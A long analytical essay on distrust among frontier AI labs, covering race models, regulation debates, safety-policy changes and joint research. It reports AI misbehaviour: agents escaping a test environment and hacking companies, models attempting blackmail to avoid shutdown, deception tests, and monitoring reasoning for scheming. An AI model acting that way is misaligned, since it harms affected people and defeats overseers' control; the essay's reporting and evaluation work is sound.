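Karpf would trust a lab's promises more if it faced severe penalties for breaking them and could not opt out. He seems to give less weight to voluntary sacrifice. He faults Amodei for going ahead with the listing, but he considers Altman less sincere, even though Altman said the same weekend that OpenAI had too much safety work to go public that year.

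### Refusing to help

People who want the labs to stop raise a more basic objection, that the labs could keep every promise to one another and still build something nobody can control. Agreements on testing depend on the tests revealing a danger in time and on somebody then knowing how to remove it. If Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as its employee Evan Hubinger says, inspectors could confirm that every lab had followed the agreed procedure without knowing whether the result was safe.

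This is why the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement asked for a prohibition. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI in the meantime. It has not become law. In November 2026, Reason magazine objected in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

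If nobody should be building these systems, then perhaps nobody should help the builders with safety either. Some members of the AI safety community think such help speeds the labs up. A company can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions or embarrasses its customers, so research that makes models more obedient also makes them more valuable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop it, and OpenAI later used it to help turn its text predictors into ChatGPT. Safety work can also mix closely with work that makes models more capable. Amodei, for example, worried about safety at OpenAI while helping to lead the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3.

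Safety researchers may also give a lab credibility it has not earned. A respected safety team attracts idealistic engineers, many of whom will end up working on capabilities. The company can also point to the team when it argues to lawmakers against stricter rules. An outside researcher who agrees to a joint project can have the same effect, even without a salary from the lab.

Another objection is that AI labs depart from ordinary engineering practice. The makers of most dangerous machines first decide what the machine is for, who will use it and where, and then make it safe for that use. AI labs build a model that almost anyone can use for almost anything, and ask their safety staff to find a general way to make it safe. Critics who make this objection would welcome lab employees trying to narrow what the models are for, but expect the labs' leaders to refuse because the companies' plans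 depend on selling the models as widely as possible.

Not all of these critics think badly of the people involved. TheZvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology*, for example, agrees with Amodei about restricting exports to China. But it objects that his January 2026 essay affirms Anthropic's commitment to racing on the ground that others will go ahead regardless. On this point it sides with Oliver Habryka, who distrusted Anthropic's strategy years earlier, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI.

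Those who favour cooperation answer that refusing to help would not stop the labs. A lab that lost its most worried researchers could hire less worried ones. Employees can also put their objections in writing, which may matter after an accident or a change of leadership. The campaign for a ban depends partly on what the labs have learned about their own systems, including Mythos's skill at hacking and the escape of OpenAI's agents. Outsiders might have learned of the escape anyway, but probably not in such detail.

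The argument for refusing to do research is strongest when the research makes a model more reliable for paying customers. It is weaker for tests for deception or dangerous abilities, because a bad result gives regulators a reason to step in and gives the lab nothing to sell. But even a test can give the lab credibility if the lab decides whether to disclose the result. A ban would also need ways to detect secret training runs, which *Pacing the Frontier* asked for, so people who want to stop the labs and people who want to slow them share some of the same work.

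A lab's record of good conduct would not be enough for supporters of a ban, because they doubt the technology as much as the company. Even without the scientific agreement and public support that the Future of Life Institute's statement demands, a lab could earn some trust by stopping its work. Its leaders could also say plainly how dangerous they think that work is. Nate Soares complained that Amodei had failed to do this on television.

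### Sacks and the fear of losing to China

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. He thinks the labs exaggerate the danger, and told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In June he had warned that overregulation could cost the United States its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Someone with those beliefs would see little benefit and a serious risk in a slowdown.

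*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports what the former czar wrote to the two labs on the night of Amodei's essay. He told them that they are the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected what he saw as their conditions. He wrote that they should stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. If the labs did not slow down by themselves, he added, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

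Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves, often against smaller rivals. Sacks infers regulatory capture from the labs' behaviour. He argues that if their leaders truly believe they are endangering the world, they can already stop, so he finds it revealing that they ask for something first. He told Bloomberg that it felt as though they were bargaining, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (凤凰网, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, also questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

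The inference is weaker than it looks, because a sincere lab could refuse the dare if it thought itself more careful than the rivals who would overtake it. Another Lawfare article points out that every lab may think this. Sacks also tells the companies to "agree" not to build superintelligence, but an agreement between competitors might get them sued. Anthropic has since delayed its next large training run without waiting for an exemption, which is close to what he asked for, though a single delay does not show that it would hold back for long.

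Sacks's point about China is harder to dismiss, and Amodei concedes much of it. In the essay that Sacks attacked, Amodei wrote that pacing within democracies can last only as long as their lead over authoritarian governments, chiefly China's. If American companies slowed by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. The two men disagree less about the principle than about how long the lead is and whether the danger justifies giving up any of it. The lead may be shorter than Sacks's figure for some abilities, since GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos at hacking.

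Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, had already responded in August to the simplest version of the argument. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they argue that slowing American labs by law would also slow Chinese ones, because the American work they copy would be less advanced. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American models, a practice called distillation, and they can steal American algorithms.

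Suppose, to use invented numbers, that American labs are eight months ahead and a new law adds six months to their next stage of work. If Chinese labs carry on as before, the lead shrinks to two months. If the slowdown also delays Chinese labs by three months, the lead shrinks to five. On this argument, a short slowdown would use up less of the lead, but the limit that Amodei described would remain, because the lead still shrinks unless Chinese labs lose as much time as American ones.

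Sacks told Bloomberg that some standards for transparency and auditing would be a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of every AI company. He does not think METR qualifies, because he considers it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Karpf's view on this is similar, though he wants to slow the labs down and Sacks opposes an industry-wide slowdown.

### Whom the rules would keep out

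Smaller companies have the more practical fear that rules which only inconvenience the largest labs could keep a new competitor out of the market. An outside audit costs money however few customers a company has. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million a year, but only 0.02% of the $25 billion a year that OpenAI was earning in early 2026.

Erick Erickson makes this case in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column that he says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely. The column cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. It also argues that Anthropic's proposals are suspiciously convenient because they include audits, which large companies can easily afford, but not product liability, which would cost Anthropic more as its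 products did more.

The column also alleges a financial motive. Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, also funds groups that campaign about AI risk, and such groups would probably supply the experts for any new regulator. This overlap is a good reason to check who appoints evaluators, but it does not show that the campaign is a commercial scheme. Tallinn co-founded CSER and the Future of Life Institute years before Anthropic existed, so his concern about AI can't have begun as a way to protect his investment.

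Supporters of regulation reply that lawmakers can exempt small companies. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, puts its main duties on large developers. This largely answers the complaint about start-ups with small models, but it helps less if a small company wants to grow or adapt a very large model that someone else released.

Developers of open-weight models have a particular reason to worry, because they can't take back a published model or watch how people use it. A duty to monitor users could therefore amount to a ban. On a podcast in July, Sacks said that treating Chinese open models as tainted by theft would put a "dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", and that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". He pointed out that the American start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, according to *David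 Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *The real AI doomsday scenario?* accuses Amodei of wanting to send open models to "software jail", and calls such models key to winning the technology race.

Large companies can profit from openness as well as from regulation, so the industry does not divide neatly into large firms that want rules and small ones that fear them. Nvidia and Microsoft led the July 2026 letter in defence of open models, and OpenAI joined after a short delay, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI also fits badly with the theory that large firms want rules to protect them from start-ups. The New York legislator Alex Bores says it tried to weaken compulsory audits, which it had little reason to do if they would protect it.

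The charge of regulatory capture is most convincing when a company asks for a rule that burdens it less than its rivals. The charge would be much weaker if a large lab backed a rule that mainly burdened itself, such as audits of only the biggest developers or strict liability for the damage its models cause.

### Liability as an alternative

People who rarely agree with each other support making AI companies legally liable for their products. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote that large AI companies should answer for their products and could face civil or even criminal cases if they released unsafe technology. Sacks said he agreed with her. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) also cites Khan, and argues that labs would slow themselves down if the law held them responsible whenever their products hacked a website. This approach would not require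 labs to trust each other or get an antitrust exemption.

Europe will soon try something like this. Constantin writes that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a maker can owe damages for a defective product even if the maker was careful.

The case for cooperation began partly from the limits of liability, since a company can't pay more than it owns. Liability works for a case like that of OpenAI's escaped agents, which broke into identifiable companies that could sue a wealthy defendant. It would do much less to prevent a catastrophe that bankrupted the lab responsible, and victims would get nothing from it if no courts survived.

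## Does distrust lead developers to cut safety work?

Supporters of cooperation, of careful leadership and of legal penalties all assume that rivalry makes labs less careful. Distrust could make this worse, because a lab that fears a rival will win has more reason to hurry. The evidence comes from mathematical models, an experiment with volunteers and a few decisions by the labs themselves. Ordinary competition for customers could also explain much of this behaviour.

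### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins, so a weaker team can catch up by skipping precautions.

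The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this risk, since only the first AI counts.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. At an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

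In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. According to the paper, this is because AI developers know what staff and money they have but not how hard the problem is. Because nothing distinguishes the teams, all n choose the same safety level and each has a 1/n chance of winning.

Suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. It then wins the races it would have lost most narrowly, so its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Its expected payoff is s when it wins and s(1 − e) when another team wins, so each extra victory is worth se, and the expected gain from cutting safety is εse/μ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n.

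The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(ne).

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(ne).

With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety level of 1 and no risk of disaster. An enmity of 0.8 lowers the safety level to 1/1.6, or 0.625, which means a 37.5% chance of disaster. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 50%. Mild enmity does no harm in this version of the model, but above a threshold the risk climbs quickly. The threshold is lower with more teams, so adding a third team at an enmity of 0.5 would raise the risk from zero to 33%.

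When μ is high, differences in ability matter much more than anything a team can gain by skimping on safety, so the race is safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change μ, since it depends mostly on the technology. They saw more hope in reducing enmity, for instance by sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects.

### Why more information can raise the risk

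The paper's most surprising result is that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capability. Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ and chooses safety level s. The runner-up can still win by choosing a safety level just over Δ below s. Its expected payoff would be about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the share of the benefit it loses when a rival wins. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader cuts its safety to that level to deter the runner-up.

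If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25. It still wins, but the chance of disaster is 75%. Teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, can't tell when a race is this close, so they don't cut safety in response.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out a middle case, in which each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams can then afford to be careful, while weak ones gamble. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ = 1:

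| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 37.5% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is never the riskiest case, but which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the model's parameters. If μ is 4 and enmity is 1, the risk is about 8% when teams know only their own capability and 23% when they know everyone's. At this μ, capabilities are spread so widely that the teams are unlikely to all be weak, but the top two may still be close.

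This finding is awkward for anyone who wants labs to be more open, but it concerns only openness about capability. A lab could let a competitor check its precautions without revealing how good its next model is. Armstrong and colleagues warn in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model does not include agreements, so it cannot show secrecy hindering them.

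### What enmity does and doesn't measure

Enmity covers distrust of a rival's aims quite well. When Musk feared in 2016 that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world", he was placing a low value on its success. But a lab might also mind losing simply because it would lose money. If it values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 0.5 for either reason, its enmity is 0.5. The model can therefore show that labs take less care when they mind losing more, but it can't separate the effect of distrust from the effect of commercial motives.

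Someone who cared only about money would probably still have an enmity well below 1, because they would survive a rival's safe success. A company that valued only its own profits might have an enmity close to 1, since it could earn nothing whether its rival succeeded safely or caused a disaster. Enmity would exceed 1 for a team that preferred a disaster to its rival's victory, but the paper leaves that case aside.

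The model doesn't include distrust of conduct, because the teams make no promises and each correctly predicts how careful the others will be. But it can be used to work out the effect of a wrong prediction. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1 would normally both choose complete safety. If one of them wrongly believes that the other will choose only 0.6, it expects a tougher race and values the other's victory at 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) instead of 0.5. Its best response is to lower its own safety to about 0.73, which gives it a 27% chance of causing a disaster if it wins. An inspection that corrected the belief would bring it back to complete safety.

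The model also leaves out that real labs compete over many releases, can respond to each other along the way, and may dislike one rival far more than another. Real labs disagree about how dangerous the technology is, while the teams in the model all know exactly how much risk they are taking.

### Later models

Later researchers changed several of these assumptions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers need many rounds to reach the goal, and those who ignore safety move faster and save money. They also risk a setback that wipes out their own gains but hurts nobody else. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about an unsafe developer and refuses its products. In these models, a developer may be careful purely out of self-interest.

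*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) keeps the original race and adds a windfall clause, a promise by companies to share extremely large profits. This promise would probably lower the commercial part of enmity, because losing the race would cost a lab less. It would do little to reassure a lab that feared how the winner would use its power.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the effect of racing into three pressures and tries to measure each one: a company discounts the future, ignores some of the danger it creates for everyone else, and wants to win the contest. All three would operate even between companies with no feelings about each other, though distrust of a rival's aims would strengthen the third by making defeat worse.

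The same paper describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies share the risk of a disaster. They can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high enough. Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also allows for secrecy, by assuming that rivals see a lab's new capabilities only after a delay. Secrecy helped in *Racing to the Precipice* because the teams made one decision and had no bargain to keep, but it is harmful when each company holds back only as long as it can see the other doing so.

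### An experiment with human players

People don't always behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of volunteers race each other. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

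Unsafe choices also added to the risk that a player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%.

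Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players, and the clearest was that people responded to their opponent's last move. In a level race, a player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of playing unsafe next if the opponent had just played unsafe. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the one further ahead was less likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated effects are small and in the opposite direction. The researchers chose all these analyses after their original predictions had failed, so another team would need to repeat the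 experiment before anyone relied on the results.

The experiment also didn't measure trust. A player who answered an unsafe move with another might have been retaliating, copying, or trying not to lose. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. Still, the result is closer to distrust of conduct than to enmity, because players reacted to what their opponents had just done. It gives some reason to think that a lab could rush because it saw another rushing, even if the two had no quarrel.

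### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

The best-known case of one lab hurrying another began in the summer of 2022, when Anthropic, then a company of about 50 people, had a chatbot more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. He decided to keep testing it internally instead of releasing it. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. According to NDTV, Amodei gave much the same reason on a podcast in February 2026, saying that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch their own models without proper safety checks.

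OpenAI was also working on chat products, and at one point its officials considered launching one alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard a rumour about Anthropic's project. He told staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, according to four people who spoke to Reuters, whose report Daily Sabah published in June 2026. One of them recalled that staff suddenly had to "ship this in two weeks". ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and Claude followed in March 2023.

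If the four sources are right, Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, because news of the model was enough to start it. This resembles the curse of too much information in *Racing to the Precipice*. OpenAI learned that a competitor was close, but apparently not that the competitor had chosen to wait. It is impossible to know whether Altman would have waited too if he had known this.

Altman's reported reaction looks much more like a response to commercial pressure than to distrust. Nothing in the account suggests that he feared what Anthropic would do with a chatbot, and wanting to avoid being second to market is reason enough to hurry. Distrust may have added to the pressure, since Amodei and his colleagues had left OpenAI two years earlier and many OpenAI employees saw their departure as a rebuke to Altman. But he might have reacted the same way to a rumour about Google, and there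 is no record of such a rumour to compare.

Amodei distrusted Altman and Brockman, yet he held back a product that could have given him a lead over them. His distrust seems to have made him more careful in this case, since he expected rivals to react badly to a release. But Amodei is an interested party, since the story is good for Anthropic's reputation. Anthropic, then a small start-up, may also have had practical reasons not to release a product to the public yet.

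There is more evidence about OpenAI's schedule than about its safety work. The Reuters report doesn't identify any test that OpenAI skipped. Toner testified that OpenAI's board learned of the launch from social media, so at least one possible check on the decision was missing, but the board might not have heard about a slower launch either. Because OpenAI had considered releasing a similar product in March, the rumour may have brought the launch forward by only about four months. The sources were also recalling events more than three years later, when the two companies were competing to go public.

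Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compared it to a prisoner's dilemma and said he wanted to change the industry so that companies no longer faced one.

### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

By 2025 labs were adding provisions about their rivals' conduct to their safety frameworks. In April OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this line drew criticism, and read on its own, it does seem to let OpenAI lower its requirements to match the least careful company.

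The full text of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is more restrictive. It allows an adjustment only after the company has "rigorously" confirmed that a rival has acted in this way. OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's stated reason for this last condition is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

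Such a clause has a sensible argument behind it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, OpenAI prevents much less harm by refusing to give the same help. Two companies that both follow the clause also can't start lowering their safeguards in response to each other, because neither may do so until somebody else has been less careful. But if a third company ignores safety altogether, both could lower their safeguards towards its level, and "more protective" might mean only slightly more protective than that company.

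The clause is broader than its announcement suggested. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing it, refers to a rival that "releases" a system, while the framework itself uses the phrase "develop or release". An unreleased model could therefore count, although outsiders would find it much harder to check OpenAI's claim about one. The framework also instructs OpenAI's internal safety group to consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, so a rival's carelessness can affect an ordinary release decision without OpenAI invoking the clause or announcing anything.

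Distrust could affect how OpenAI applies the clause, because a company that already thinks badly of a competitor may be quicker to decide that the competitor's safeguards are not comparable. But the clause doesn't mention any particular rival or anyone's motives, and a lab that respected its competitors might still want protection from losing customers to a careless newcomer. The text shows what OpenAI allowed itself to do, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has lowered any safeguard. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

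Anthropic had a similar provision earlier. Its first policy, in 2023, said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second, in October 2024, covered any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Many people thought the company had promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, and Anthropic failed to correct them.

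### Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise

Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. The February 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strongest protections are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

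The main reason given in the policy is that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. According to the policy, if one paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that one-sided promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Futurism.

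Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post announcing the change. It said its danger thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states.

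Only part of this concerns rivals. Without competitors, Anthropic's tests would be just as ambiguous and its models just as hard to protect from foreign spies. The argument about rivals is mainly about their conduct, since Anthropic assumes that other companies would carry on with weak protections while it stopped. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this "has not yet arisen", so it was preparing for something it expected its competitors to do.

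The change also matters because Anthropic now needs evidence about its competitors before it is bound to act. Under the old policy, it started with strong safeguards and could lower them if a rival was careless. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do or if it has a clear lead. It promises to match its competitors' protections, and to delay if necessary, when it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with highly capable models can make a strong case for safety.

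Suppose Anthropic thinks it 60% likely that all its competitors are careful. That estimate would hardly have justified lowering its safeguards under the old policy, but it probably isn't high enough to require stronger ones under the new policy. Doubt about rivals, which used to favour keeping stronger safeguards, now favours weaker ones. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. A company that distrusts its competitors is also less likely to be convinced by the evidence they offer.

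Anthropic made two other promises about competitors. If it clearly leads them, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case for safety, but only while it believes its lead is significant. If a competitor finds a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it might not delay a model to do so.

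Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and added regular public reports on the risks of its models, but it gave up a promise about future models, which will probably be more dangerous than the present ones. Whether this counts as cutting safety work depends on whether such a promise counts as safety work. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop.

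Breaking the promise may have increased distrust in turn. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had gone back on its word, and that some concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute denied that the labs were victims of the race. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," he said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, because they had spent years holding up regulation that would have bound them all. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point, writing that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should be pushing harder for strong rules.

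Commercial pressure would have led to much the same policy. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors as well as influence over safety, and Anthropic's leaders had reason to worry about both the business and safety. The published documents can't show which worry mattered more. They also can't show whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise if doing so had seriously harmed the company, because it changed the policy before reaching the levels at which that would have become clear.

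Later events suggest that one company can do more on its own than Kaplan claimed. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training after its agents escaped from a test environment in July. Anthropic later delayed its next large training run. Each company slowed down without waiting for the other, even though they still competed fiercely and distrusted each other.

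## Has joint safety research survived the rivalry?

Researchers at rival labs have worked together on safety since 2016 and were still doing so in 2026. At first they invented methods and ran experiments together, but by 2025 they were mostly testing each other's finished products and issuing joint warnings.

### Two papers across company lines

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had six authors, from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah of Google led the work. They wanted to turn vague fears about AI into problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could work on, and they used a cleaning robot to illustrate five of them. The robot might knock over a vase because its instructions didn't mention vases, or block its own camera because it was rewarded whenever it detected no mess. The other three problems were how to supervise a system whose work takes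 too long to check, how to let it experiment without doing damage, and how to keep it reliable in conditions that differ from its training.

A year later Amodei and Paul Christiano, who had both worked on that paper, were at OpenAI. With Jan Leike and Shane Legg of DeepMind and two others, they published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train a system to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. A person watched pairs of clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A second program learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices. The system then practised whatever earned high scores, and the person judged new clips as it improved. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated robot could do backflips.

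OpenAI and DeepMind gave up little by cooperating on the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". AI researchers published most of their work at the time, so each lab would probably have released similar research anyway. OpenAI was a nonprofit with nothing to sell. The researchers also came from a small group that moved between the same few employers. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both worked on the paper, later co-founded Anthropic, and their coauthor Jan Leike joined them in 2024.

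OpenAI's staff worked with Hassabis's staff at DeepMind even while OpenAI's leaders feared what he might do with powerful AI, so the collaboration did not depend on good relations between the companies' leaders.

The safety technique that OpenAI and DeepMind worked on together in 2017 was an early form of the reinforcement learning from human feedback behind ChatGPT. At the time, people at both labs had little reason to think that a safety technique might be worth a great deal of money.

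### The Frontier Model Forum and a joint warning

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, an industry nonprofit that gave the labs a permanent channel for cooperation. Amazon and Meta joined later. Felstead lists these six companies, but not Musk's xAI, as its members in 2025.

The forum runs an AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research and started with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors. In March 2025 it announced an agreement for members to voluntarily tell each other about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. Felstead found very few public details about how the arrangement works, so outsiders can't tell how often the companies use it or whether a warning from one has ever changed what another did.

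The forum's best-known use is against copying. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using it to share information about developers who copy their models through distillation. Sharing helps because a developer that one lab blocks can turn to another lab's model. The companies can also cite safety, since a copy may have much of the original's ability without its safeguards. But stopping copies also protects their revenue, so they would have good reason to cooperate on this even if they cared nothing about safety.

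Felstead thinks a body like the forum can help companies coordinate on broad principles, communicate jointly about policy and share some information. He expects binding commitments and hands-on sharing of expertise to come from labs dealing directly with each other.

In July 2025 researchers from several labs published a joint paper on the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer. OpenAI (2025), whose staff worked on the paper with Anthropic's, summarised it as concluding that monitoring this reasoning is a "fragile but effective" way to understand whether a model may be scheming. The subject suits joint publication because all the labs would lose something if common practice made the reasoning less informative, and a general argument for preserving it doesn't reveal how any of them trains its models. The paper resembles the 2016 list of problems more than the 2017 experiments,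 because it is mainly about what the field should pay attention to.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

The most substantial joint project since 2017 was a cross-evaluation in June and July 2025, in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for unsafe behaviour. They published the results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem before answering. Each company used the tests it already ran on its own models.

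Press accounts differ on how much the companies opened up. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) and OpenAI's own report make clear that all six models were already public. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* described "closely guarded AI models", and iAfrica reported special access to versions with fewer built-in safeguards. OpenAI reached Claude through a public API, the interface that lets a customer's software use a model. The companies' special arrangement was to relax some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, which OpenAI called common practice when testing for dangerous abilities.

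The table gives some of the main results. Those from Anthropic's tests come from a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

| Tester | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| OpenAI | Factual questions, without access to the web | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered far more but made more errors |
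| OpenAI | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies |
| Anthropic | Simulated requests for help with drugs, bioweapons and terrorist attacks | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing to help than o3 or the Claude models |
| Anthropic | Wrongly refusing a request in extreme cases | o3 did so about 4% of the time, Sonnet 4 less than 1% |

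In one of the deception scenarios, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and later found that breaking the promise would get a much better result. In another, it faced an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished. Anthropic had an AI investigator carry out 50 open-ended audits of each model, each about 100 conversation turns long. Anthropic found that every model would sometimes attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down if the simulated scenario gave it a clear opportunity and a strong motive.

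Neither company used the exercise to attack the other. Anthropic concluded that o3 was better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to the models, each in roughly 20 disguised forms, and the Claude models scored slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI could have published only those scores, but its researchers read through the errors and decided that mistakes by the automatic grader explained most of the gap.

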